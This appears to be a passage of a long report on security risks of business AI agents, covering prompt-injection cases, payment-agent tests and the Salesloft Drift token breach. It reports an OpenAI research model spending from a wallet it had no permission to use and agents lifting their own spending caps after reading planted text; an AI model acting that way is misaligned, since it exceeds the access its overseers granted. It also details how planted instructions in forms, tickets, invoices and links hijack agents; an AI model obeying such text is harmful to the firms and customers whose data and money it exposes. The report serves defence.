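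Capsule's other finding, ShareLeak, concerned Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The attacker wrote instructions in the comments field of a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. Copilot Studio combined the comments with the agent's standing instructions in a single text, and the model followed the attacker's instructions. The agent then read customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists and emailed them out. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious but did not stop the emails, so the alert was useful mainly for investigating afterwards.

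Microsoft patched ShareLeak on January 15, 2026, about seven weeks after Capsule reported it, and customers didn't need to install anything. MITRE published the official catalogue entry, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026; CVE-2026-21520), a week later. CSO Online reports that data left despite the warnings and that Microsoft then issued the patch in response, which doesn't support Claw Times's claim that the patch failed to prevent the theft. The patch probably stopped Capsule's attack but did not give the model a reliable way to tell a form's contents from its own instructions. A firm can reduce the remaining risk by asking whether an agent that handles comments needs the whole customer list or permission to email any address.

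### Agents that answer the public

ForcedLeak and PipeLeak both needed an employee to ask about the planted record. Zenity had already shown that attacks could work without that step in August 2025, when it presented a group of exploits called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat security conference. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* lists ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein and Google Gemini among the targets.

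To demonstrate an attack on Copilot Studio, Zenity copied a customer service agent that Microsoft had presented as an example of good use. The consulting firm McKinsey had built the original. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) explains that the original answered customers by searching internal knowledge and data without human involvement. Zenity's attacker first emailed the copy to learn which tools it had, then emailed again telling it to fetch records with its Salesforce tool and send them back. The agent replied with dozens of complete customer records, as many as fitted into one message. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months.

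The records came from Zenity's own copy, so the demonstration shows that the design was unsafe, not that McKinsey or its clients lost anything. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) finds the report sobering, although its writer generally distrusts security companies' reports after seeing too many overhyped ones. Salesforce Ben reports that Zenity identified more than 3,000 deployed agents at risk of revealing their internal tools. Revealing tools was only the first stage of the attack, so the figure does not show how many of those agents would also have handed over customer records.

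Zenity's agent had broader permissions than it needed. To answer a customer's question about an order, it needed only that customer's orders, but it could fetch anyone's for whoever emailed it. A program that limited each search to records linked to the sender's address would have cut the number of customers whose records were exposed from dozens to one, though a thief who could forge a customer's address might still have obtained that customer's records.

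Zenity's attack on Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, changed data instead of stealing it. The Decoder reports that planted customer records led the assistant to replace customers' contact addresses with ones the attacker controlled. According to The Jerusalem Post, the false entries were service requests, and messages meant for customers then went to the attacker. Employees send the information out themselves over the following weeks, in ordinary emails to the addresses in their database, so nothing suspicious need leave the firm on the day of the attack. The model gave too much weight to a stranger's request, but an agent that sorts service requests also has no obvious need to edit contact details.

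The attack on ChatGPT is harder to blame on a permission, because the victim had deliberately connected Google Drive and was entitled to read everything in it. The attacker needed only the victim's email address to share the poisoned document mentioned earlier. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of the Black Hat talk, the attacker could then read the victim's Drive and control the current conversation and later ones, for example by steering the user towards a bad business decision. Limiting the connection to one folder would have reduced the loss, but it would also have made the assistant less useful for the searches people connect it for. OpenAI patched the flaw after Zenity reported it.

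### A weak agent that calls in a stronger one

Firms that want to limit each agent's permissions often divide the work among several agents. ServiceNow, whose software runs helpdesks and other internal services at large companies, offers agents called Now Assist that can find one another and hand over tasks. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that this feature could undo the limits created by dividing the work.

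Costello calls the method second-order prompt injection. The attacker's text reaches a low-privileged agent, which can then, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, recruit a higher-privileged agent to carry out the instructions. The Hacker News (2025) reports that attackers could copy out company data, change records and gain further privileges. According to AppOmni, the attack also worked with ServiceNow's protection features turned on.

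This resembles the OMNI-LEAK experiment, in which a database agent passed a planted request to an email agent through a coordinator. The builders of that system connected its agents on purpose, but Now Assist's default settings put agents into the same team and let them discover each other, so a customer could connect two agents without deciding to. With such defaults, splitting Pennick's agent into a reader and a sender would give little protection.

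Costello says the finding "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. The main fault therefore lies in the settings, although a model that screened requests more strictly would have refused to pass this one along. AppOmni recommends changing the settings to keep agents with different duties apart, have a person supervise powerful ones, and turn off the option that lets them act unsupervised. Customers have to make these changes themselves, whereas Microsoft repaired Copilot's flaws centrally. AppOmni also recommends its own monitoring product, but the other measures do not require it.

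### A support ticket with access to the whole database

Software developers connect agents too, often with far greater rights than a sales clerk would have. Supabase hosts databases for people who build apps, and its MCP connector lets a coding agent query them. In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis built a test app on Supabase with a customer support desk and connected it to Cursor, a program in which developers write code with an AI agent. Pomerium sets out who could do what:

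| Who | Rights in the database |
|---|---|
| Customer | Could create a support ticket and add messages to it |
| Human support worker | Could read and answer tickets, but not open sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | Could run any query on any table |

A customer acting as the attacker wrote instructions to the agent in a support ticket. The support worker might have read and ignored them. When the developer asked the agent for the latest tickets, the agent followed the instructions and read a private table of access tokens. According to MCP Directory, it then wrote the contents into the ticket's thread. The attacker opened the ticket and read the reply.

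The data did not leave by email or web request, so a firm that monitored only those channels would have missed the theft. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, points out that one connector supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

The database had row-level security, a set of rules that decide which rows each user may see. Those rules worked for the customer and the support worker, but the agent held a key designed to bypass them. This makes the Supabase case the clearest example of a permission fault causing most of the damage. A support worker who believed the ticket still couldn't have opened the table. With only the support worker's rights, the agent couldn't have opened it either, and a read-only key would have stopped it from writing the tokens into the thread.

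Supabase replied in September 2025 with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, which restates the scenario and argues for several layers of protection. It describes what an attacker could do to a database set up this way. General Analysis had used its own database, so the headline claim that the connector "can leak your entire SQL database" describes a possible loss. Supabase is right that no single filter would be enough, but the layers aren't equally strong, and the database key matters more than any attempt to recognise hostile tickets.

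### GrafanaGhost and a dispute about clicks

Firms use Grafana to chart how their systems and sales are doing. According to SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost*, it often has broad access to financial figures, customer information and records of the firm's computers. Outsiders can get text into such a tool without filling in a form, because a server's logs may record whatever a visitor sends.

In April 2026 Noma reported that planted text could make Grafana's AI assistant send company data to an outside server. The attack got past the product's safeguards and sent the data out through an image, as in ForcedLeak. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* reports Noma's claim that the attack required no user interaction.

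Grafana Labs, which makes the product, disagreed. It confirmed and promptly fixed a flaw in how the assistant displayed images, but its security chief, Joe McManus, said a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to act on the hostile text, even after the assistant had warned them about it. Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection* adds that the company found no evidence of exploitation. According to daily.dev's summary, Noma replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and ran silently.

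The accounts conflict on how far the model was at fault. According to Grafana, the assistant detected the danger and a person overrode it, while Noma says the assistant simply followed the instructions. Both companies have an interest in their version, and a recording of the full exchange would be better evidence than either statement. They agree that the image flaw was an ordinary programming fault, and fixing it closed that route for data to leave, whichever account is correct.

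### One edit permission in Google's chatbot platform

Dialogflow CX is a Google service for building chatbots, such as customer service bots for shops and banks. Developers write playbooks that guide the conversation, which can include short pieces of code. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (July 2026) showed that someone with permission to edit one chatbot's playbooks could take over other chatbots in the same Google Cloud project.

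Within a project, all the chatbots that used such code ran it in one shared environment, which Google managed. Code from any of them could overwrite the file that ran the code for all of them. Varonis replaced that file with its own version in a test project. It could then read customers' conversations with the affected chatbots and insert text into the replies, including a request to log in again that would capture a password. An attacker could then restore the original playbook so that the developer's screen looked normal. Google's logs didn't record that the file had been overwritten.

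The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attack "did not touch the model at all". A model that never obeyed planted text would not have prevented it, because the code could supply a reply without calling the model. The fault lay entirely in a permission that appeared to cover editing one chatbot's script but also gave control over neighbouring chatbots. An attacker needed that permission first, so the danger came from a dishonest employee, a contractor or a thief with a stolen account, not from a customer typing into the chat window.

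Varonis also found that the shared environment could reach the internet freely, even when a customer had set up a security perimeter to keep project data inside. Google received the report in November 2025, issued a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Neither company knows of any attack that used the flaw, so PointGuard AI's *One Permission Turns Google Dialogflow CX Into a Rogue Agent* treats it as a proof of concept. Varonis and Google advise customers to check old records for unexpected playbook edits, which may be the only trace a careful intruder would have left.

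Google handled a related finding differently. Unit 42 showed that agents deployed through Vertex AI, another Google Cloud service, received such broad default permissions that an attacker who compromised one could use it against the organisation's other systems. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), an AI-generated entry, records that Google responded by updating its documentation and issuing guidance. Guidance protects the customers who read it and narrow the permissions. Pennick, which has no cloud engineer, would probably keep the defaults.

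### A link that builds its own agent

ChatGPT's workspace agents can act in Outlook, Gmail, Slack, Google Drive and other services, and can run on a schedule. An employee describes the agent in plain language to a builder program, connects the accounts, chooses which actions need approval, tests the result and publishes it. In June 2026 Zenity found an attack, which it named AgentForger, in which one click on a link could trigger all of these steps without the employee deciding anything.

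The link opened the real ChatGPT site and contained the attacker's description of an agent. The agent builder followed the description as though the employee had typed it. It attached accounts the employee had already connected, so no consent screen appeared. It turned off approval for Outlook actions, published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. Even the test preview ran the agent on the real accounts. Once the agent was running, the attacker could send orders to the employee's mailbox and receive the results by email.

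Most of the attacks above use a firm's existing agent for one task. AgentForger gave the attacker a new agent with an employee's access, which kept working after the browser was closed. According to the technical account from Zenity Labs, the victim had to be logged in, have access to workspace agents and have at least one connected account. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) is less exact and describes every organisation that used workspace agents as exposed.

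Zenity traces the attack to two faults. One is cross-site request forgery, an old website weakness in which a link makes a logged-in person's browser send a request the person never intended. The other is that the builder let plain-language instructions change the approval settings. The model's judgement is hard to fault here, since the instructions arrived through the same channel as the employee's own requests.

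OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the description, and that there was no sign of abuse. This blocks the forged request, but the approval settings would become a problem again if an attacker found another way to get text into the builder, perhaps through a document that an employee pastes in as a starting point. If switching off approvals had required a person to use a screen that the builder cannot operate, the forged agent would have had to ask the employee before sending its first email.

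## Attacks that end in a payment

A thief who gets an agent to send money has nothing left to do once the transfer clears, while one who steals customer records still has to sell or use them. The attack needs only an untrusted source and a payment tool, which is why Pennick had two such paths in the earlier count.

That count is too low if the agent can lose the firm money in ways other than making payments. If it can also edit suppliers' bank details and the prices on orders, it has three tools that can cost the firm money, and there are 2 × 3 = 6 paths.

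Anyone who sends Pennick money can write a payment reference, so the payment service can also bring in text from strangers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test in which the sender of a €0.02 transfer put instructions in its description. When the recipient asked the digital bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could be made to deliver a phishing message. The test moved no money beyond the two cents. If Pennick's agent reads payment references, the firm has three untrusted sources and nine paths.

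### A trip for nothing

In December 2025 the security company Tenable showed that a firm can lose money without any payment leaving its account. Its researchers used Copilot Studio to build an AI travel agent that could make and change bookings without staff. According to SecurityBrief UK, they gave it demonstration customer records and told it to verify a customer's identity before sharing information or changing a booking.

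The agent needed permission to edit bookings because customers change their plans, but the same permission let it edit the price. The researchers used a prompt injection to get the agent to cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0.

The identity rule was just an instruction to the model, so the edit permission was the only limit on what the fooled agent could do. If the builders had let the agent change dates but left prices to an ordinary program, the same request would have failed. Tenable did not measure how often the attack worked. A real travel company would probably notice a free holiday in its accounts, though it might miss a 15% discount.

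### An invoice with a new account number

Invoice fraud does not require an AI agent. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails in August 2026. The senders posed as top executives and told accounts departments to make payments of nearly $50,000, using an invented email thread as evidence. Australia's cyber agency notes in Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* that small firms are frequent targets because they often approve payments and account changes based on an email, without verifying them independently.

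Say Pennick buys about €6,200 of wall tiles each month from Azul Norte, an invented Portuguese manufacturer. In March an email arrives with an invoice in Azul Norte's usual layout and a note that the company has changed banks. The agent updates Azul Norte's account number in the payment service's supplier list. No money moves that day, so the owner isn't asked to approve the change.

In April the real Azul Norte sends its invoice. The agent matches it to the order and asks the owner to approve the €6,200 payment because it is above €1,000. The owner sees a familiar name and the expected sum, and approves. The money goes to the thief, and Pennick finds out in May, when Azul Norte sends a reminder.

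The March email need not contain a hidden command, because suppliers do change banks and the agent may simply believe the notice. Firms already have three common checks against this fraud:

| Check | Against the Azul Norte fraud | If one agent does every step |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back: someone phones the supplier on a number already on file | Catches it, because the supplier knows of no change | Disappears, unless a person still makes the call |
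| Two approvers | Catches it only if one of them compares the account with earlier payments | Shrinks to the owner, who sees what the agent prepared |
| Matching the invoice to the order and delivery | Misses it, because the April invoice is genuine | Survives if ordinary code does the matching and the agent cannot edit orders |

Matching is good at catching invented invoices, since they have no matching order. It would also catch the Azul Norte fraud if the program compared the account number printed on the April invoice with the one in the supplier list, but matching usually covers only goods, quantities and prices.

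The call-back is the most reliable of the three and the easiest to lose. An agent that works by email may try to verify the change by replying to the message, but that reply would go to the thief. Adding a second agent as an approver would help little if it looked up the same altered record. Pennick would do better not to let an agent edit suppliers' accounts, and to have the bookkeeper phone the supplier whenever one asks for a change, which might mean a few calls a year.

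Criminals have begun to email invoices with hidden instructions for AI agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that the security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026, and reported four days later. The emails carried invoices for around $88,000, mostly went to financial controllers, and contained an instruction that an email agent could read but people could not see. They show that attackers tried this method, but not that any agent paid. The tactic seems to be new. In June, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the prompt injections Sublime was seeing in real attacks tried to persuade AI security tools to pass a malicious email as harmless.

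### What the buyer signs

Payment companies are trying to tie each payment an agent makes to something a person approved. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 with more than 60 supporting firms, among them Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the buyer has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for a buyer who is present:

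1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the basket.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate, which authorises the purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which authorises the payment. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's signed record.
3. A separate screen, which no language model may operate, shows the terms to the buyer and obtains the buyer's approval.
4. The shop checks the Checkout Mandate, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the Payment Mandate, both in ordinary code. If someone has altered the basket since the shop signed it, the fingerprints don't match and the purchase stops.

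A buyer who will be away signs limits in advance, such as a budget and a list of permitted shops. The agent later signs the final basket with its own key, and the shop and payment companies check that the basket is within the limits.

A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of a key approved certain terms and that nobody has changed them since. It can't prove that the agent chose honestly or that the limits matched what the buyer wanted. If a planted product description led the agent to a bad pair of shoes, the buyer's signature approving them is still valid.

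Signatures would still have helped Pennick if Azul Norte had signed its invoices and the agent had known the supplier's key, because the thief could not have forged the signature. The thief would then send an email announcing a new key, which someone would also have to check by phone.

Other schemes restrict payments less. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released in September 2025, gives the shop a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The card networks have focused on recognising the agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their requests so that shops can tell them from other automated visitors, and Mastercard's Agent Pay issues card tokens tied to registered agents. These measures make stolen tokens less useful and unknown programs easier to refuse, but they do little to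 stop an approved agent with a valid token from paying the wrong seller. In April 2026, *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026) described adoption as still at an early stage.

### Tests of Google's protocol

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether an attacker could influence a purchase before the buyer signed. They built a shopping system on the first version of AP2, with four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They used invented data and ran ten trials under each of three conditions.

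When product descriptions were honest, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. Debi and colleagues then acted as a dishonest seller and planted an instruction in one description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the buyer's request. In the last ten trials, they acted as a dishonest user and asked for other customers' stored details. The system disclosed such details twice and made a partial attempt three more times. The mandates remained valid in all of these trials.

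With only ten trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. The true success rate could be anywhere from 69% to 100% for the ranking attack and from 3% to 56% for the disclosure attack. The ranking attack counted as a success if it put a product at the top of a list. The buyer still had to approve the basket and the payment, and someone who wanted a different brand might have refused. If the buyer had instead signed limits in advance and left, any shoes within those limits would have been bought without that approval. The disclosures are a more ordinary fault, since a program that released details only for the logged-in customer would have prevented them. Debi and colleagues recommend checks of that kind, outside the model.

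Google released version 0.2 in April 2026, with defences against replay, in which someone presents the same mandate twice. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed it and listed 48 threats. To rank them, they averaged a conventional severity score, *C*, with a score for how much the agent's autonomy adds, *A*, both out of 10. They then took off 3%, because the attacks were demonstrations and not exploits seen in production:

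score = 0.97 × (*C* + *A*) / 2.

Poisoning what the agent reads before the buyer signs has *C* = 8.3 and *A* = 6.5, which gives a score of 7.2. This counts as high because it is at or above 7.0. The score for replaying a mandate rises from 6.3 with one agent to 6.7 with several, because several agents can present the same mandate at once. Eight of the 48 threats scored high in at least one of five arrangements of agents and tools.

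The scores rank threats by severity, not likelihood, and assume that no defences are in place. Aviv and colleagues showed that all eight high-scoring threats were feasible, but on a system they built themselves, because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Like Debi and colleagues, they conclude that a valid signature does not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted.

Attackers can also exploit a payment protocol without misleading the buyer's agent about what to buy. Under the x402 protocol, a program pays for each web request it makes. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) demonstrated attacks that required few resources and in which either the seller provided a service without being paid or the customer paid and got nothing.

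### How often a payment agent pays the wrong party

AgentDojo included transfers to an attacker in its simulated bank, and later payment tests have been much larger. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) ran a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool between March and August 2026. Participants chatted with an agent at a simulated bank and tried to make it pay someone its rules did not allow it to pay. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 recent models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

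Where the rules permitted only certain recipients, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs, or about 0.18%. When a fixed program checked each transfer against the list of permitted recipients, there were no forbidden transfers in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 payments still went through. Uchibeke's company makes the program, but has released the data for others to check.

The true failure rate could be above zero even though the test recorded no failures. Because one participant's attempts tend to resemble one another, Uchibeke counts the 790 sessions instead of the individual runs. A standard rule of thumb for zero events then gives an upper limit of 3 / 790, or 0.38% of sessions. The low rate for the unprotected models is an average over attackers whose success varied widely. Two sessions accounted for half of the forbidden transfers, and one batch of forged receipts produced nearly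 all the successes in one part of the test.

Pennick's weak point would be its supplier list. After the March email, the list has the thief's account for Azul Norte, so a program that checks payments against the list would approve the April transfer. The check protects the firm only if the agent cannot edit the list.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) gives a small example of a list of approved addresses working as intended. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each ran a cryptocurrency wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained planted text. Both models ignored a false invoice with a swapped address, but both proposed a deposit to a fake service that the attacker had inserted into documentation. The list stopped the payment. The models knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful.

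Spending caps need the same protection as lists. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that planted text could lead agents with access to both a mailbox and a wallet to lift their own spending cap. This happened at least once with seven of the ten models, but never with a Claude model. The wallet's maker has since added a warning.

An agent can also lose money to a seller whose identity is genuine. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Three models passed 79 tasks without payment or budget errors, but nine fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price accounted for 79% of these incidents. A list of approved recipients would not stop either, because the recipient is correct and only the amount or number of payments is wrong.

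A person could catch such overcharging, but the review can cost far more than the payment. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) measured a median agent payment of $0.007 and calculates that one human review costs 143 times as much, or about a dollar. Limits on purchases worth less than a cent therefore have to be in code. For a €6,200 tile invoice, the cost of the bookkeeper's review or a phone call is trivial.

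### Money reported lost

Few losses have a known amount and an identifiable victim, and the known cases mostly involve cryptocurrency, where no bank can reverse a transfer. In March 2025 an intruder broke into the control panel of AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency on the social network X, and had it send 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, from its own wallet. The agent's developer confirmed the theft. The intruder gave the orders through the control panel rather than by planting text for the agent to read.

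*AI Wallets Under Attack*, an overview by the cryptocurrency company Spark, describes a larger loss, of $500,000. It involved a router, a service that passes an application's requests to whichever AI model is cheapest or fastest. Researchers who tested 428 routers found 26 that secretly inserted tool calls, stole credentials or drained wallets. In the $500,000 case, the thief obtained the wallet's private key, which gives control of the money without having to persuade a model. Spark also cites a 2026 report by the security company CrowdStrike in which prompt injection led to at least one theft of cryptocurrency, but doesn't give the amount or name the victim.

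OpenAI has reported a similar accident, with no attacker involved. According to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026), on June 26, 2026, an internal research model needed to pay fees while testing a trading app and spent tokens from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value.

That makes one loss that the agent's own developer confirmed, one $500,000 loss reported second-hand, and one theft of unstated size. None of these accounts identifies a business that lost money because its agent followed payment instructions in an outsider's text. Attempts are easier to find, including Sublime's invoices and the web pages with hidden payment orders described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). In *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises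 par email*, published in May 2026, the security company Darktrace counted only a handful of attested victims of prompt injection of any kind.

The true number may be higher. If Azul Norte's money went to the wrong account, Pennick would probably report an invoice fraud to its bank and the police, and might never discover that the agent had made the change. But few agents are authorized to make payments yet, and that alone is reason to expect few losses.

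### Who bears the loss

When a fraudster deceives a bookkeeper, it is at least clear whose decision the law should examine. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by a British security think tank, considers a very small business whose AI agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with new bank details in hidden text, and the agent pays it. British rules offer two ways to recover the money, but neither clearly fits this case.

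Banks must promptly refund payments that the customer did not authorise. But a customer can consent in advance. This business knowingly gave its agent authority to pay invoices, so the bank can argue that the business authorised the payment. The business can reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not whoever planted text in an invoice, and the rules do not settle which of them is right.

The second way is through a scheme, in force since October 2024, that reimburses victims who were tricked into making a payment themselves. It applies when a fraudster uses dishonesty to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and the rules do not make clear whether deceiving the consumer's software counts. The scheme covers consumers, charities and microenterprises. A microenterprise has fewer than ten employees, so Pennick, with thirty, would not be covered even if it were British.

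Signed mandates provide better evidence about a disputed payment, but they don't settle who is responsible for it. AP2's documentation raises the question of who is accountable when an agent's transaction turns out to be fraudulent or wrong, but the specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) explains that the records can show what information each party received, but they don't settle what should happen when an agent buys something the user never approved. Signed mandates might even weaken the buyer's position, since the bank can cite a valid signature in its favor.

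Six large banks have warned of new fraud and payment risks from shopping agents (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). In October 2026, Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, urged customers to understand the risk of a "liability transfer". Banks would like customers to carry more of the losses from agent payments, so the warnings are partly an opening negotiating position.

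Until a court or regulator decides, much may depend on how a firm described the agent's authority at setup. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider discretion to choose recipients. If Pennick had granted only the narrower permission, and could show that nobody had verified the new account, it could argue that it never consented to the April payment. That argument would be harder to make if Pennick had just told the agent to pay the invoices.

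## Breaches and accidents that have happened

In August 2025, thieves copied customer records from hundreds of companies using keys belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent. They had stolen the keys from Drift's maker, Salesloft, so they did not need to trick the agent's model. Thieves have since stolen from other software vendors in much the same way. Reports by victims and investigators show how the attackers moved between connected business systems.

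### Salesloft Drift: one vendor's keys to hundreds of databases

Drift talks to visitors on company websites and collects sales leads. A company that wanted those leads in its customer database gave Drift an OAuth token for its Salesforce account, and some companies also connected Google mailboxes or other services. Salesloft therefore held tokens for a great many businesses. The theft ran through four places:

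1. From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs.
2. The intruder then entered Drift's part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), where Salesloft rented its servers, and took the tokens of Drift's customers.
3. Between August 8 and August 18, the intruder used the tokens to export records from one Salesforce account after another.
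4. The intruder searched the exported records for passwords and for keys to AWS and Snowflake, a service in which companies store large amounts of data.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes the first two steps, based on an investigation by Mandiant, the Google-owned firm the company hired. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the other two. No step involved a language model, so an ordinary contact form with the same tokens would have exposed the same records.

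Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google and Mandiant, concluded that the thieves searched the customer databases mainly for credentials to other systems. Tyler McLellan, one of the Google analysts, explained the scale of the theft in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. He said a single token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

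On August 9, the thieves also used Drift's tokens to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. The tokens covered only accounts linked to Drift, so the thieves could not reach other mailboxes at the same companies. Salesloft had at first told customers without a Salesforce link that they were safe, and Google corrected this on August 28. Until then, companies that had connected only their email to Drift had reason to think they didn't need to act.

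Parts of the breach are still unexplained. In early September 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub, how they moved from there to AWS, or why the tokens were stored where they were. According to Mandiant's closing summary, the intruder copied secrets along with the code. One of those secrets may have given them access to AWS, but Salesloft has not said publicly whether it did.

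The number of victims is also uncertain. Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by September. That count is surely too low, because many firms had no obvious reason to announce a loss of business contacts. But Google's figure may include firms that lost tokens but no data.

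### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, used Drift to let visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by any victim.

On August 9 the thieves tried a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, but it didn't work. Cloudflare could not tell where they had found it, though it may have come from another victim's records. On August 12 they logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen Drift credential. Over the next two days they listed the kinds of records, counted the accounts and contacts, studied how support staff handled cases and checked how many requests Salesforce would accept.

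After about two days of inactivity, they came back to count the support cases. On August 17 they switched to a different server and copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job to hide what they had done.

The stolen text included customers' names, contact details and correspondence with support staff, but no attachments. Cloudflare does not ask customers to send passwords or keys, but some paste them into messages when asking for help with a fault. The company searched the stolen text, found 104 tokens for its own services and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had used them. If the thieves had used the tokens before Cloudflare replaced them, they could have gone on from Salesloft's code to the systems of Cloudflare's customers, even if those customers had never heard of Drift.

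Salesloft cut Drift's connections on August 20, three days after the export. Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on August 23. It told its affected customers on September 2, 16 days after the thieves had taken their messages.

Victims could have detected the breach, but only if they were watching during a three-minute export on a Sunday. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) argued that they could not have detected it because all the activity went through an app they had already approved. But the app was connecting from unfamiliar addresses with unfamiliar software, and it exported far more than a chat agent would. Cloudflare rebuilt the whole sequence from the logs that remained.

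### Where the Drift chain could have broken

Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, also used Drift. The thieves had a valid token for Okta's Salesforce account and tried to use it, but they got nothing. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses, and the thieves were connecting from somewhere else.

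This is unusually good evidence for a defence, because the same attackers used the same kind of token against firms with and without the setting. Okta sells security products, including one that ties a token to the program it was issued to, but the setting that stopped this theft is part of Salesforce. Salesloft had published the addresses from which Drift would connect, so other customers could have used the setting too. Many did not, because somebody has to get the addresses from every vendor and enter them by hand, as Okta's security chief told CyberScoop. Okta adds that many other software services do not offer the setting.

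After the breach, Salesloft stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub, replaced the secrets it found in its code and isolated the points where Drift connects to other services. Any of these changes, made earlier, might have kept the intruder away from the customers' tokens.

A customer without network restrictions could still have protected most of the text by giving the chat agent a narrower scope, since an agent that opens new support cases has little need to export old ones. Cloudflare also advises firms to search their own support cases for keys and passwords. Pennick's customer database probably has a few of these, such as the login for a supplier's ordering site that a clerk once saved in a notes field. Deleting them takes an afternoon and would help whether the thief came in through a vendor, a clerk's password or a misled agent.

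### The same method at Gainsight and Klue

Two months after the Drift thefts, attackers did much the same at Gainsight, whose software helps companies keep track of existing customers. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), they broke into Gainsight from late October 2025 and used stolen tokens to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta says the number of accounts is undisclosed, but also mentions tokens for more than 200 organisations. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again reports no loss. Gainsight had published its network addresses before the attack, so its customers could have blocked tokens used from any other address, as Drift's customers could have.

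The next large case came in June 2026 at Klue, which gives salespeople information about their competitors. Its product connects to Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive, SharePoint, Zoom and several other services. On June 12 Klue detected that an intruder had used an old credential to get into the system that runs those connections. According to Huntress, one of the victims, Klue had created the credential to test a connection that it later abandoned, but had left it active (Millward, 2026, *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*).

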